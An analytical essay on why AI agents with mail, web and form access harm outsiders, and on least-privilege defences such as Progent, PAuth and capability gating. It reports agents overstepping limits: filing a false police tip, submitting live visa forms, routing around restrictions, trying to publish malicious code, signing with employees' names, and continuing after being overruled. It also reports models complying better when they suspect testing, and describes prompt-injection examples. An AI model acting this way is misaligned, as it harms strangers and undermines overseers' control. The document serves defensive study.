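The operator's story is unverified, and Shambaugh has estimated the odds of three explanations. He sees a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the post without anyone's instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator ordered the attack or saw it coming and let it happen, and a 5% chance that a human posed as an agent.

His main evidence for the first possibility is the account's pattern of activity on GitHub. He charted it in an earlier post, also in the AI Incident Database, and found that the account had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. The attack came eight hours into that period. The attack post was also researched and written faster than a person could have managed, and it contained the kind of factual errors that language models make. The apology is evidence against a deliberate provocation.

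However, the operator is anonymous and has an obvious reason to play down their part. They could message the agent throughout those 59 hours, and no public log shows whether they did. The regular activity shows that software was running the account, which bears mostly on the 5% possibility, but it doesn't rule out a short message from the operator. The odds are therefore a careful personal judgement by the person the post attacked, and a reader could reasonably move some of the 75% to the 20%.

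The remedy depends on which of the two happened. If the agent acted alone, the post was a public side effect, and a private page or a review before publication would probably have prevented it. If the operator wanted the attack, the post was the agent's task, and limits that an operator sets for an agent don't restrain the operator. In that case, only GitHub, which hosted the site, or the law could have stopped it.

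### The agent that ran a café

Andon Labs leased a café in Stockholm in 2026 and put an agent called Mona in charge of it. The company has also put agents in charge of a vending machine business and a shop in San Francisco. A staff member says in AJC's *The barista is human* (2026) that the company told Mona to try to make a profit, be friendly, work out the details for itself and ask for new tools if it needed them. Mona could hire staff, negotiate with suppliers, place orders, send email and apply for permits.

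Many of Mona's mistakes cost the company money. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* summarises the account Andon Labs published in May. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. It placed ten orders with one supplier of disposables in 48 hours, which wasted $106 in delivery fees. After it missed a wholesaler's deadline, a barista came in on a day off for an emergency delivery at five in the morning.

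Other mistakes affected outsiders. When Mona got an order wrong, it often sent the supplier several emails with the subject "EMERGENCY" to change or cancel it, according to the passages of the company's report that Willison (2026) quotes. Mona applied to the police for permission to seat customers outdoors and attached a sketch of the street, though it had never seen the street. The police sent the sketch back for revision, and the café later got its permit. Mona also wrote to the alcohol licensing department under the name of an Andon Labs employee because it reasoned that officials would answer a human name faster. The company told it to stop, but it did so again under another employee's name.

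Some of these recipients could protect themselves better than others. A supplier can charge for changed orders or drop a customer who causes too much trouble. A permit office has to process whatever arrives, and the public pays for its time. The two employees found their names on messages they hadn't written, addressed to a regulator.

A list of permitted recipients would not have helped, because a café has good reason to write to its suppliers, the police and the licensing department. A limit on quantity would have caught the ten orders and some of the emergency emails. The false names are harder to prevent, because a sender can sign an email with any name. If the messages came from Mona's own mailbox, restricting the account would have made no difference. A program could have held any outgoing message signed with a staff member's name, but someone would have had to foresee the problem.

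The police could have stopped the application by requiring BankID, the electronic identification Swedes use to sign in to official services. Andon Labs noted that the police's online service didn't ask for it. A service that requires such identification blocks an agent that has no identity of its own, whatever its operator has permitted. The requirement also excludes people without the right papers, which may be why the police didn't impose it.

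Andon Labs describes the café as a controlled environment for finding failures before agents run businesses unsupervised. The company formally employed the baristas itself, so that nobody's livelihood would depend on the agent alone. This protected the staff much as the sandbox protected MJ Rathbun's operator, but suppliers and officials had no similar protection. Willison argued that such experiments should keep a person in the loop for any action that affects outsiders. That would have added little work here, because a café this small shouldn't need to send many emails. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reported in November that the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days.

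### Later reports about ordinary products

Reports from later in 2026 concern products the public uses, but they rest on much thinner evidence. Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online* (2026) describes a user's allegation in September that ChatGPT had emailed the FBI from their Gmail account without permission.

If the claim is true, the user may have turned off ChatGPT's approval prompts for Gmail, and so allowed it to send emails without intending this particular one. If the prompts were on, either the software failed to ask or the user clicked through the prompt. The conversation record and account settings would show which of these happened. Until someone produces them, no one can tell from this case which part of the permission failed, or even whether the agent exceeded it.

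A month earlier, news reports covered ChatGPT's new integration with Apple's Messages app on the Mac, which can read and answer messages. According to the OECD's *ChatGPT Integration on Mac Sends iMessages Without User Consent* (2026), a security flaw let ChatGPT send messages without the user's approval. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, collects reports of AI incidents, and software wrote this summary of the news coverage. The title refers to messages that ChatGPT sends, while the summary describes a flaw that would let it send them. If the flaw was as described, these users would have been relying on an approval step that didn't work, whereas the Village's organisers and MJ Rathbun's operator had set up no such step for outgoing messages.

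Agents have also begun writing to academics who study machine consciousness to discuss the agents' own consciousness. Tom's Guide's *This isn’t a Turing test scenario* describes multiple cases. Agents in the Village wrote to strangers because their goals seemed to call for it. The agents writing to academics may have had similar reasons, but a recipient can't tell from the email what the operator asked for.

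### The cases compared by permission

The table leaves out the Messages flaw and the emails to consciousness researchers, because too little is known about the permissions and instructions involved.

| Case | Permission held | Instruction | Action | Who bore the cost | Missing part of the scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Village, autumn 2025 | Gmail, to any address | Reduce poverty; create a popular game | About 300 attempted emails, most with false statements | Charities and journalists | Recipient, content |
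| AI Village, Christmas 2025 | Gmail, to any address | Do random acts of kindness | Unsolicited thank-you notes | Pike and other recipients | Recipient |
| MJ Rathbun, February 2026 | GitHub account and public website | Fix bugs in scientific software; blog often | A post attacking a named person | Shambaugh | Content, duration |
| Stockholm café, spring 2026 | Email, supplier orders, official web forms | Run the café at a profit | Repeated orders, a made-up sketch, false names | Suppliers, officials, two employees | Quantity, content |
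| FBI email, September 2026 (alleged) | The user's Gmail | Unknown | One email to the FBI | The user and the FBI | Unknown |

Permission to send mail led to the most varied harm, and no single limit would have prevented all of it. A list of approved recipients would have stopped the Village's emails, which a daily cap would not have reduced. The list would not have stopped the café's emails, but a cap would have reduced its repeated orders. An operator has to work out which mistake is likely for the job, and can get some guidance from the agent's goal. An agent told to do something for the world in general has no natural set of correspondents, so its operator needs to supply one. An agent that runs a business mostly writes to people who expect to hear from it, so the content and number of its messages matter more than who receives them.

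A published post has no recipient field. Anyone could read MJ Rathbun's post, and it harmed the one person it named, Shambaugh. Software can't reliably judge whether a post is fair, but it could hold for the operator's review any draft that mentions someone the agent has recently dealt with. That rule would have caught the attack on Shambaugh, but it would also have held many harmless posts that credited a maintainer for helpful advice.

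Limits on an agent's use of public web forms that need no credential have to come from the agent's tools and network access, or from the organisation that owns the form.

The instructions did not mention the people who ended up burdened in any of the documented cases. The operators set a goal and left the agent to decide whom to involve. Least privilege is hard to apply to a goal like reducing global poverty, because nobody can say in advance which permissions the agent will need. The Village's approval gate avoids this problem by postponing the decision until the agent has a specific message to send to a specific person.

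The same permissions can also hurt the person who grants them. Summer Yue asked OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to delete or archive, and to do nothing until she told it to. By her account, which Willison reproduces, the inbox was so large that the software had to condense the conversation and lost her instruction in the process. The agent began deleting mail, and she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. The damage was to her own inbox, so she noticed at once and had every reason to intervene. The operator of MJ Rathbun, who wasn't the one under attack, let that agent carry on for days.

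Taking away a permission can cause new problems. *Agents of Chaos* reports eleven case studies from a test, not a deployment. In one, an agent under pressure to protect a secret had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its whole email client without reliably checking that the sensitive information was gone.

### Why these cases give no rate

To calculate a failure rate, we would need to know how much agents sent or published and how much of it went wrong. Collections of incidents include only some of the failures, and those aren't typical. Pike is famous, and Shambaugh runs a blog and knew how to analyse the agent's activity. The Village publishes its logs, and Andon Labs publicises its agents' failures because finding them is its purpose. An ordinary company whose agent sends a false sales pitch has no reason to announce it, and the recipient may assume a careless human sent it.

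The Village's autumn emails suggest that many such incidents go unreported. A few dozen emails arrived, most containing false statements. Only one charity replied, to decline the tool, and the episode became known because the organisers wrote about it.

Publicity can also inflate a count. The AI Incident Database files Shambaugh's two posts as separate reports of one incident, so counting reports counts the same attack more than once. The labels in such collections can also be unreliable. OECD's *AI-Managed Café in Stockholm Raises Labor and Ethical Concerns* (2026) describes the café as having caused no direct harm in its machine-written summary, but refers to violations of labour rights in the note explaining its classification. A sudden rise in recorded incidents might mean that agents were behaving worse, that more people were using them, or that newspapers were covering them more.

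Anthropic's sample of tool calls has the opposite limitation. It provides a total but doesn't record which messages were mistaken or unwelcome. Sage has released more than a year of Village transcripts to researchers, who could use them to find both numbers for one deployment. They could count the emails the agents sent, check the claims in them and see how many people replied. These counts would come from agents with unusually open-ended goals, and they would miss recipients who were annoyed but never wrote back.

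## Are written instructions enough to keep an agent within its limits?

Most of the operators in these cases had written little about the people their agents might bother, so better instructions are an obvious remedy to consider. An agent works under two sets of instructions. The model's developer writes a general account of how its models should behave and uses it in training. The operator adds instructions for the particular job, which the model receives as text along with the task. Neither set can block a tool call, so both depend on the model to apply them when it chooses an action.

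### What developers ask of their models

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) lists controlling side effects, expressing uncertainty and staying within bounds among the ways to reduce the impact of a model's errors. For agents that work alone for long periods, OpenAI asks for an agreed "scope of autonomy" that sets which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when the agent has to stop and ask. The scope also needs an end point, such as a time limit. An operator who specified all of this carefully would have most of the six-part scope described earlier.

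Many operators won't write instructions that cover every detail, and OpenAI plans for that. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company expects agents to fill in missing details themselves "while carefully controlling real-world side effects". Suppose an assistant working for a software project's maintainers is considering whether to question three more users about a crash. It would have to decide whether those messages were a detail of the task or a side effect, and the maintainers might have decided differently.

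Anthropic's equivalent document for Claude is *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026). Askell and Carlsmith, who wrote much of it, put safety first and ethics, including honesty, second. By safety they mean not undermining appropriate human oversight of AI during the current phase of its development. Anthropic acknowledges that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on long autonomous jobs, and encourages Claude to keep working in ways that people can see and reverse. It asks Claude to take special care before potentially destructive actions, because that is when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay. If Claude can't do a task as specified, Anthropic would rather it reported this than got round a safeguard.

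These requests are sensible, but they leave the final decision to the model, and they suit some actions better than others. A model can easily recognise that wiping a database is destructive, but a thank-you note to Rob Pike destroys nothing, so an agent that thinks the note is kind has no obvious reason to pause before sending it.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

In an automated test Anthropic was running in July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, had to invent example tasks for randomly selected live web pages and carry them out. One page concerned an unsolved homicide and had a form for sending tips to the police. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions barred the model from signing in to a site, opening an account, typing in personal details, buying anything or making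 a destructive submission, but did not rule out submitting a form.

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July the model submitted a tip. It wrote that it might have information about the case and that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. The page contained no description of the perpetrator. The model asked the police to get in touch but left the name and contact fields empty.

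The form belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where members of the public share information about unsolved killings (The Straits Times, *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police*, 2026). The police department treated the tip as spam and didn't pass it on for investigation. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 or 8 October (accounts differ). It disclosed the case on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The police called the delay unacceptable. They also said that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families" (Fortune, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026).

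Anthropic judged that the incidents in its report had "minimal real-world impact". That seems fair for this tip, but it was due to the police department's handling of spam. A tip with a plausible name and telephone number might have taken up a detective's morning.

The model kept to nearly all of its instructions. It didn't log in, open an account or buy anything, and the empty name field is consistent with the rule about personal data. Only the ban on destructive submissions might have covered the false tip, but a false tip deletes nothing. The word "destructive" is unclear in the same way in the tool labels described earlier.

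A person given this list would have known not to invent evidence in a murder case. A developer's general principles are supposed to give a model the same knowledge, but they didn't here. The case is a poor test of the January constitution, though, because Haiku 4.5 came out the previous October. Anthropic tentatively suggests that the model was only producing example content for the task and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. If so, a reminder to be honest might not have helped, since the model may not have treated its text as a statement to anyone. An instruction not to submit forms would have addressed the problem more directly.

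Anthropic could add that instruction as a sixth prohibition. But a page can also have a live chat window, a button that casts a vote or a link that places a phone call. Each added prohibition covers only a case that somebody has already found or imagined, and on randomly selected pages the model will eventually come across others.

### Agents that go beyond their instructions

A second failure in Anthropic's tests is harder to attribute to an incomplete list. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that the task was to complete a practice version of a government form. When the practice page failed to load, or the model closed it, the model went to the US State Department's live website and submitted applications there. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) cites a State Department official who said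 there had been one application in May and 19 in August, all for non-immigrant visas. The department processed none of them.

Neither news account quotes the instruction, and its wording matters. If the instruction was only to complete the practice form, it didn't mention the live form, much as the Philadelphia list didn't mention tips. If it was also to stop before submitting, it covered the live form too, because submitting any form would have broken it. In either case, the model was given a specific form to work on and used a different one. The first application went in three months before the rest, but Anthropic learned of them only in late September, through an audit it had begun in July. A written instruction produces no alert when a model ignores it, whereas software that refuses a request can record the refusal.

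Anthropic calls most of the behaviour in its report "persistence", meaning that Claude, when it can't finish a task as given, works around a restriction instead of stopping. Other examples include reaching paywalled data and using link-shortening services to get round limits on a tool that fetches web pages. The Philadelphia tip doesn't fit this description, because nothing was blocking the model there.

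Calling the model persistent describes what it did but doesn't explain why it put finishing the task ahead of a restriction. The idea is more useful for prediction, because it implies that agents will break rules mostly when their task is stuck. Suppose the maintainers' mail tool refuses an address that isn't on its list. A persistent assistant might ask the same person its question in a public comment on their project, which would bother them just as much and also make the exchange public. Cross points out that finding a way round obstacles is also what makes agents useful, so a developer can't simply train it away. For example, operators want an assistant that tries a second search when the first returns nothing.

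In September, Anthropic assessed more serious incidents that occurred during cybersecurity tests. It uses a harsher word for these, "recklessness", which it defines as "a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task". In the worst of them, Claude Mythos 5, a more powerful model, made a long effort to publish malicious code on PyPI, a public site that supplies most of the packages Python programmers install. Anthropic also found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. This is a serious problem for written limits, because a rule against harming outsiders won't stop a model that has concluded they are part of a simulation.

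Some agents appear to break an instruction because they disagree with it. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) describes a constructed test, with no real recipients, in which Anthropic was about to launch a model that seemed to have failed a safety test. When Claude raised the problem, a simulated version of the company's chief executive reviewed the evidence, rejected the concern and told it to stop. Claude kept raising the alarm and helped a fictional employee blow the whistle. An operator who tells a model "don't contact anyone about this" is relying on it to agree, or at least to defer. Many readers will sympathise with Claude in this case, but the model's judgement will sometimes be wrong.

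Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report it published with that model in February 2026, also describes emails the model sent without authorisation. These are hard to classify because they may not have been prohibited.

OpenAI agents meant only to read the web made over 15,000 edits to a public wiki. In a separate failure, OpenAI's agents posted 53 users' images online, according to the company, and nobody can take back an image once a stranger has saved it.

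### How often models disobey

The available figures differ widely. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, challenged Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs (21%) and that its actions affected real people and organisations. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for the earlier Mythos Preview, reports that the Preview model got round a restriction in less than 0.01% of completions.

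Much of the gap arises because one figure is a rate per completion and the other is a rate per run. A completion is one stretch of model output, and a run can contain many, so a tiny rate per completion can become a noticeable rate per run. The Institute also tested under unusual conditions. It had deliberately left internet access on, the model's cybersecurity safeguards were off, and the task was to break into something. There is no reason to expect the same behavior in a fifth of ordinary email jobs.

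Even the lower figure is not negligible for an agent that works all day. If the maintainers' assistant produced 250 completions a day and got around a restriction in one of every 10,000, it would do so about once every 40 days. Most of these cases would probably be trivial, such as trying a second route to a file, but the maintainers couldn't tell in advance which ones would involve a stranger.

Tests may also make models look more obedient than they are. Upstox, an Indian broker that publishes news, reported that Opus 4.6 reasoned explicitly about whether it was being tested and generally complied better with safety expectations when it suspected a test. Anthropic called the effect moderate and didn't think it was hiding important problems. An operator's clean trial run is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, particularly if the trial used made-up names and addresses.

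Better training should lower these rates, but the kind of training matters. Anthropic reports on its Alignment Science Blog that one approach reduced misbehaviour on the test it was aimed at but not on separate automated audits. Training on demonstrations of good behaviour was often insufficient too. Teaching Claude to explain why some actions were better than others worked better. So did training it on documents about its constitution and fictional stories about AI systems that behave admirably, although these looked nothing like the tests. This supports giving a model reasons as well as rules, which an operator can easily do in a prompt. The reason in "Don't submit forms, because real people read what arrives" extends the rule to chat windows and comment boxes. However, Anthropic's evidence is about training, and a reason in a prompt may have less effect.

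### Listing what is allowed

Anthropic's instructions to Haiku listed what the model must not do and left everything else open. An operator can instead list what the agent may do and disallow everything else. For the test on random pages, the list might have allowed the model to open links, scroll and use a site's own search box. Sending a tip to the police would then have been disallowed even if nobody had anticipated it.

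The main argument for a list of permissions is that an omission mostly affects the operator who made it, who can also correct it. If the operator forgets to permit something useful, the job stalls, and the operator quickly finds out and can add the permission. With a list of prohibitions, a stranger may be harmed by an omission, and the operator may not hear about it for 72 days.

A list of permissions in a prompt is still an instruction, so it only works if the agent follows it. A model that went to a live visa form when its practice form failed could just as easily visit a site that isn't on its list of permitted sites. The choice between prohibitions and permissions is therefore separate from the choice between writing a limit down and having software enforce it.

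| Limit | An action nobody foresaw | An action the agent attempts despite the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Written prohibitions | Goes ahead, like the Philadelphia tip | Goes ahead |
| Written permissions | Ruled out, if the model treats the list as complete | Goes ahead |
| Prohibitions enforced by software | Goes ahead | Blocked on that route |
| Permissions enforced by software | Blocked | Blocked on that route |

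Enforced permissions do best in both columns. If the browser in the visa test could have opened only the practice site, the model would have reached a page that didn't load, and the test would have failed without involving the State Department.

Software can't enforce every distinction that a written instruction can make, though. It could allow only the "safe" web requests described earlier, which are meant only to read information. Most search boxes would then work, and most tip forms would be blocked. But the rule would also block ordinary searches on some sites that use the other kind of request, and a badly built site may change something in response to a safe one. The instruction "use the search box but don't send anyone a message" expresses what the operator wants much better, provided the model follows it. An operator can use software to set a rough outer limit and instructions to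 set finer limits within it.

A list of permissions also does little to limit an agent if its entries are too broad. "May submit forms" would have allowed the homicide tip, and "may send email" would have allowed every message in the AI Village. Operators will be tempted to write broad entries because a narrow list leads to refusals, and each refusal interrupts somebody.

### Tasks that nobody can list in advance

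The standard objection to permission lists is that the actions an open-ended task requires can't all be listed in advance. In Haiku's test, for example, the model had to invent its own tasks for random web pages, so an operator could hardly have listed the useful actions beforehand. A research assistant has a milder form of the problem, because which sites it needs depends on what it finds in the first few.

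The objection is correct about the task, but it applies less to permissions to send or post, because an agent may need to read almost anything without needing to send anything. The maintainers can't predict which old bug reports, manuals and discussions their assistant will consult about a crash, but they can predict that it will need to write only to the user who reported the crash. They could let it read anything and permit only that reply. Haiku's designers could have kept their random pages and run the test on saved copies, where a submitted form would not have reached anyone.

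That leaves jobs that require contacting strangers, such as finding charities that might want a new tool. The operator can't list every recipient at the start, and a list of permitted actions would have to include the dangerous one, messaging strangers. For these jobs, the operator has to decide on each message as it comes up or let the model decide.

Relying on software alone also has a weakness, because an agent with a browser can register for a new mail account, as Willison noted about the AI Village. Sign-up pages are ordinary forms on ordinary sites, so software that blocked them all would block a large part of the web. Anthropic's list for Haiku prohibited creating accounts, and nothing in the published reports suggests that Haiku created one.

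Anthropic's account of persistence makes Willison's point seem less reassuring. An agent whose mail tool works has no reason to open a new account. The instruction starts to matter when software has blocked the agent, which is also when models have been most inclined to look for a workaround. Operators would therefore be relying on the instruction when it is least dependable.

Written instructions can be more likely to work if they tell the agent what to do when it gets stuck. "Don't create accounts" rules out one action but leaves the agent with an unfinished task. "If the mail tool refuses an address, stop, and leave a note for the maintainers with the message you wanted to send" gives it a way to finish. This is consistent with the constitution's preference for reporting failure, and the operator only has to read the notes. MJ Rathbun's operator did the opposite, telling the agent to respond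 to people itself and not to ask. Developers can also train agents to choose the weaker of two tools when it is sufficient, so that fewer tasks depend on an instruction alone to keep the agent within its limits.

After Anthropic's own incidents, Bot Mutiny reports, the company turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations rather than rely on better wording. Access was to stay off until Anthropic could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. It also began moving its internal agents to centrally managed systems with strong containment, and conceded that, for now at least, training a model to behave well isn't enough by itself. It has built software that blocked every described case in testing, which is encouraging but only weak evidence that it would block cases nobody has described yet. A company loses only some realism by disconnecting a test, but the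 maintainers can't do the same with an assistant whose job is to answer users.

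## How can permissions be cut down to what a task needs?

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege in 1975, in a paper on protecting information in computer systems. Under this principle, the maintainers' assistant should be able to send only the answer to a bug report while it works on that report. The principle is easiest to follow for a program that always does the same job, because its developer can list what the job requires. An agent may get a different job every hour, so nobody knows which permissions it needs until the job arrives.

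### Why agents strain the principle

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) contrasts an agent with an Android app. The app's developer chooses from a fixed list of permissions, and an analyst can read the app's code to see whether it needs them. An agent has no such code to read. In the paper's example, a user tells a browser agent to "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done". The agent needs to open that issue's page and write in the comment box, and should have no access to anything else on GitLab or in the user's browser session.

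If the user then asks for a summary of issue 745, the agent no longer needs to write there. The software could erase the agent's working memory and derive new permissions from the new request, but the agent would lose whatever it had learned. If the software keeps the memory, text from the issue page, which a stranger may have written, can influence the new permissions.

Operators often grant an agent enough permissions for all its tasks at once. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant that connects to GitHub with an older, broad kind of token. The assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can access. To summarise one repository's open issues, it needs two read-only tools. A narrower token would be enough for that task but not for the next one, which might be to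 repair a failing build.

### Five levels of restriction

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) lists five levels at which a system can cut an agent's privileges: tool inventory, invocation, argument, data and delegation. The table applies these levels to the maintainers' assistant while it answers one crash report.

| Level | What the system decides | For the crash report |
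|---|---|---|
| Tool inventory | Which tools the agent can see | Tools for reading and replying, but none for publishing blog posts |
| Invocation | Whether this step needs the tool | No sending until the assistant has a draft |
| Argument | Which values the tool accepts | A reply to the reporter, without attachments |
| Data | How much information comes back | This thread, not the whole mailbox |
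| Delegation | What a sub-agent inherits | A sub-agent that searches old issues cannot send mail |

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an audit of common agent frameworks, found that the frameworks let developers control which tools an agent has but do not, by default, check whether each call is authorised.

Limiting the data an agent can read protects people the agent never contacts, because it can't disclose a message it never received. A related measure removes personal details from what the agent passes to its tools. *ToolMinimize* (2026) describes software that does this, but its 90 test scenarios used simulated model profiles with fixed behavior, so they don't show how much unnecessary personal information real models share.

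*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a system that sets a limit on permissions for the whole task before the agent reads any text from the code repository. When the agent starts a sub-agent to do part of its work, it must request permissions for the sub-agent, which can receive only those within the limit.

For sending and posting, limits on the arguments of a tool call matter most. The AI Village's note to Rob Pike and a welcome reply to a bug reporter could use the same tool at the same stage of a task and differ only in the address and the text. A rule that only limits which tools an agent may use would allow both or block both. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of ordinary OAuth scopes. In its simulation, a check of the operation alone passed every call that kept the permitted operation but changed the recipient or the amount.

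The text of a message is harder to check than its address or attachments. A program can search the text for a password or a forbidden phrase, but this would not have caught the Village's invented endorsements, which were ordinary English sentences. A blog post has little besides its text for a program to check.

### Progent: a policy that changes during the task

Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks every tool call against a list of rules. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the rules from the user's request, but ordinary code enforces them.

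In one worked example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice with the subject "TODOs for the week". The first policy allows only a search for that email. In the email, Alice asks for a summary of recent mail to be posted to the user's Slack account, so the policy model proposes rules for reading mail, looking up the user's Slack name and posting a message. After the agent finds that the Slack name is "alice", the model narrows the posting rule to that recipient.

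One of the recent emails contains an attacker's instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address. If the agent tries to do so, the software blocks the call because no rule allows sending email. The agent gets an error message and can still post the summary.

The same malicious email could cause the policy model to add a rule that allows sending. Progent guards against this with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. A new policy takes effect automatically only if the old policy already allowed every call that the new one allows. Any other change needs approval. Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement.

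In tests on two collections of simulated tasks in which attackers plant instructions, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% without a defence to 1.0% on AgentDojo, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB. Agents completed ordinary tasks about as often as before. A simpler defence, in which a model picks the necessary tools in advance and removes the rest, did worse on both security and task completion. It ignores the arguments passed to a tool, so it must either remove a tool that the task needs or allow any use of it.

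Shi and colleagues had the system approve every expansion, to imitate a careless user, so the guarantee about expansions contributed nothing to those main results. The results show that the policy model seldom wrote a dangerous rule. Even a fixed policy, written once from the user's request, reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer had fairly little to do.

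*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (March 2026) objected that hostile text could cause an update to loosen the limits, and that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand. The May 2026 version of Progent addresses the first objection, as long as whoever approves expansions of the agent's permissions reads them.

### PAuth: the service works out what to expect

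Progent runs on the operator's side. In PAuth, the system described in *Beyond OAuth*, the service that receives the call checks whether it is permitted. PAuth is designed on the assumption that the agent itself may be compromised.

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of their Citi credit card balance from their Chase bank account if the balance exceeds $1,000. The user signs the text of the request, and both companies receive it. Chase's own language model translates the request into a short program in a restricted form. Ordinary software then extracts the one call that Chase should expect, a transfer to Citi of a quarter of the balance. When Citi reports a balance of $1,200, it signs that figure so that the agent can't alter it. Chase then accepts a payment of $300 to Citi. If the agent tries to pay $301 or to pay somebody else, Chase asks the user about that payment.

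To test the checks, Sharma and colleagues wrote 634 calls that departed from the user's request, for example by changing a recipient or skipping a condition. PAuth stopped all of them and would have asked the user about each. It also let all 100 legitimate tasks through without asking the user, but only after the researchers had rewritten the vague ones. With the original wording, 71 passed. One of the others was to add a new colleague to "the necessary channels", and the researchers rewrote it to name the channels.

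PAuth suits payments better than correspondence because a bank can calculate the right amount in advance, and nobody can do that for the wording of an explanation. PAuth treats anything that a model composes during the task as unpredictable, so the service has no value to check it against and asks the user. If the maintainers' assistant wrote its own replies, their mail provider would presumably ask them about every one. The provider would also receive the text of the task. If a service doesn't adopt PAuth, an organisation can run the checks itself, but then it has to keep its checking software secure.

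### Risk-aware causal gating: hiding "send" until the task needs it

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) proposes limiting permissions at the level of individual tool calls. For each tool, a developer records what it requires, what it produces and how risky it is. Risky tools also have an authorisation condition. For "send email", a trusted step must have confirmed the recipient.

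Before each step, the software searches for a chain of tools that leads to the goal. It shows the agent only the next tool in that chain, and withholds a risky tool until that tool's condition is met. If the user asks the agent to reply to Dana's email about the budget, "send" appears only after the agent has found the email, read it and written a draft. If the user asks only for a summary, "send" never appears.

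The search scores each chain as the number of steps plus λ times the total risk, counting a low-risk tool as 0, a medium-risk tool as 1 and a high-risk tool as 4. At λ = 0.5, a high-risk step adds 3 to the score, the same as three harmless steps. With this setting, the search sometimes chose a forbidden shortcut and stopped, and half of the tasks that legitimately needed a risky action failed. At λ = 2, a high-risk step adds 9. The search then took the longer, authorised route, and every task succeeded.

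Iyer and Babu then ran seven commercial and open models on 80 simulated tasks with planted instructions. A similar filter without the risk rules let 25% of the attacks trigger a risky call, and gating reduced this to zero. All seven models completed every task that required an authorised action. The rate was 25% for every model because a quarter of the tasks contained a shortcut that the simpler filter exposed. The experiment therefore confirms that a model can't call a tool it doesn't have, but it provides little evidence of how often real tasks contain such shortcuts.

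Once "send" becomes available to the agent, nothing checks the address or the text. The protection also fails if an outsider's email can mark a recipient as confirmed.

| System | What writes the limits | What enforces them | Attacks or off-task calls that got through | Legitimate tasks | What it leaves open for mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | A model, from the user's request | Code between the agent and its tools | 1.0% and 3.9% in two tests | About as many completed as without it | Whether the text is true or welcome |
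| PAuth | Each service's model, from the signed request | The service that receives the call | None of 634 | 71 of 100 passed without a question; all 100 after rewording | Any wording the agent composes needs approval |
| Risk-aware causal gating | Developers, who label each tool | The software that lists the tools | None, at λ = 2 | All completed, at λ = 2 | Address and text, once "send" appears |

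Operators whose agents do the same job every day can write the limits themselves. In an experiment in *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), the researchers specified the permitted actions for each task in advance, the service enforced them, and the agent could not write or widen its own permissions. Shi and colleagues found that rules written by hand stopped the attacks on ASB that Progent's automatic policies had missed. Those attacks mostly used tools whose names and descriptions resembled those of harmless tools, so a person who already knew which tools to trust had an advantage.

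### A policy for the software project's assistant

Answering bug reports is a repetitive job, so the two maintainers could write a policy for it in four rules:

1. The assistant may reply in an existing email thread, and only to people who have already written in that thread.
2. It may not attach files from private folders.
3. It may send at most five messages a day.
4. Any message outside these limits waits for a maintainer.

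The mail tool's software would apply the rules. It would take the names of the people in the thread from the mail records, because the assistant's own list might be wrong. The table shows what happens when the assistant tries to send six messages.

| Message | Result | Is that right? |
|---|---|---|
| An explanation of the crash, to the user who reported it | Sent | Yes |
| A question to three other users about whether they have seen the crash | Waits under rule 1 | Yes; the maintainers may not want to bother them |
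| A reply to the reporter with a server log attached, which lists other users' addresses | Waits under rule 2 | Yes |
| The reporter's own log, returned with the faulty line marked | Waits under rule 2, because the project files all incoming logs in a private folder | No; the reporter already has the contents |
| "You're welcome", as the sixth message of the day | Waits under rule 3 | Yes; nobody needs it |
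| A reply to the reporter that quotes a paragraph from a confidential security report | Sent | No; it reveals an unrepaired flaw |

Both mistakes occur because the maintainers used a file's location to judge whether it was confidential. The harmless log is in a private folder, and the secret paragraph is in the body of an email, where rule 2 doesn't apply. The reporter waits a few hours for the log, but nobody can recall the paragraph once it is sent.

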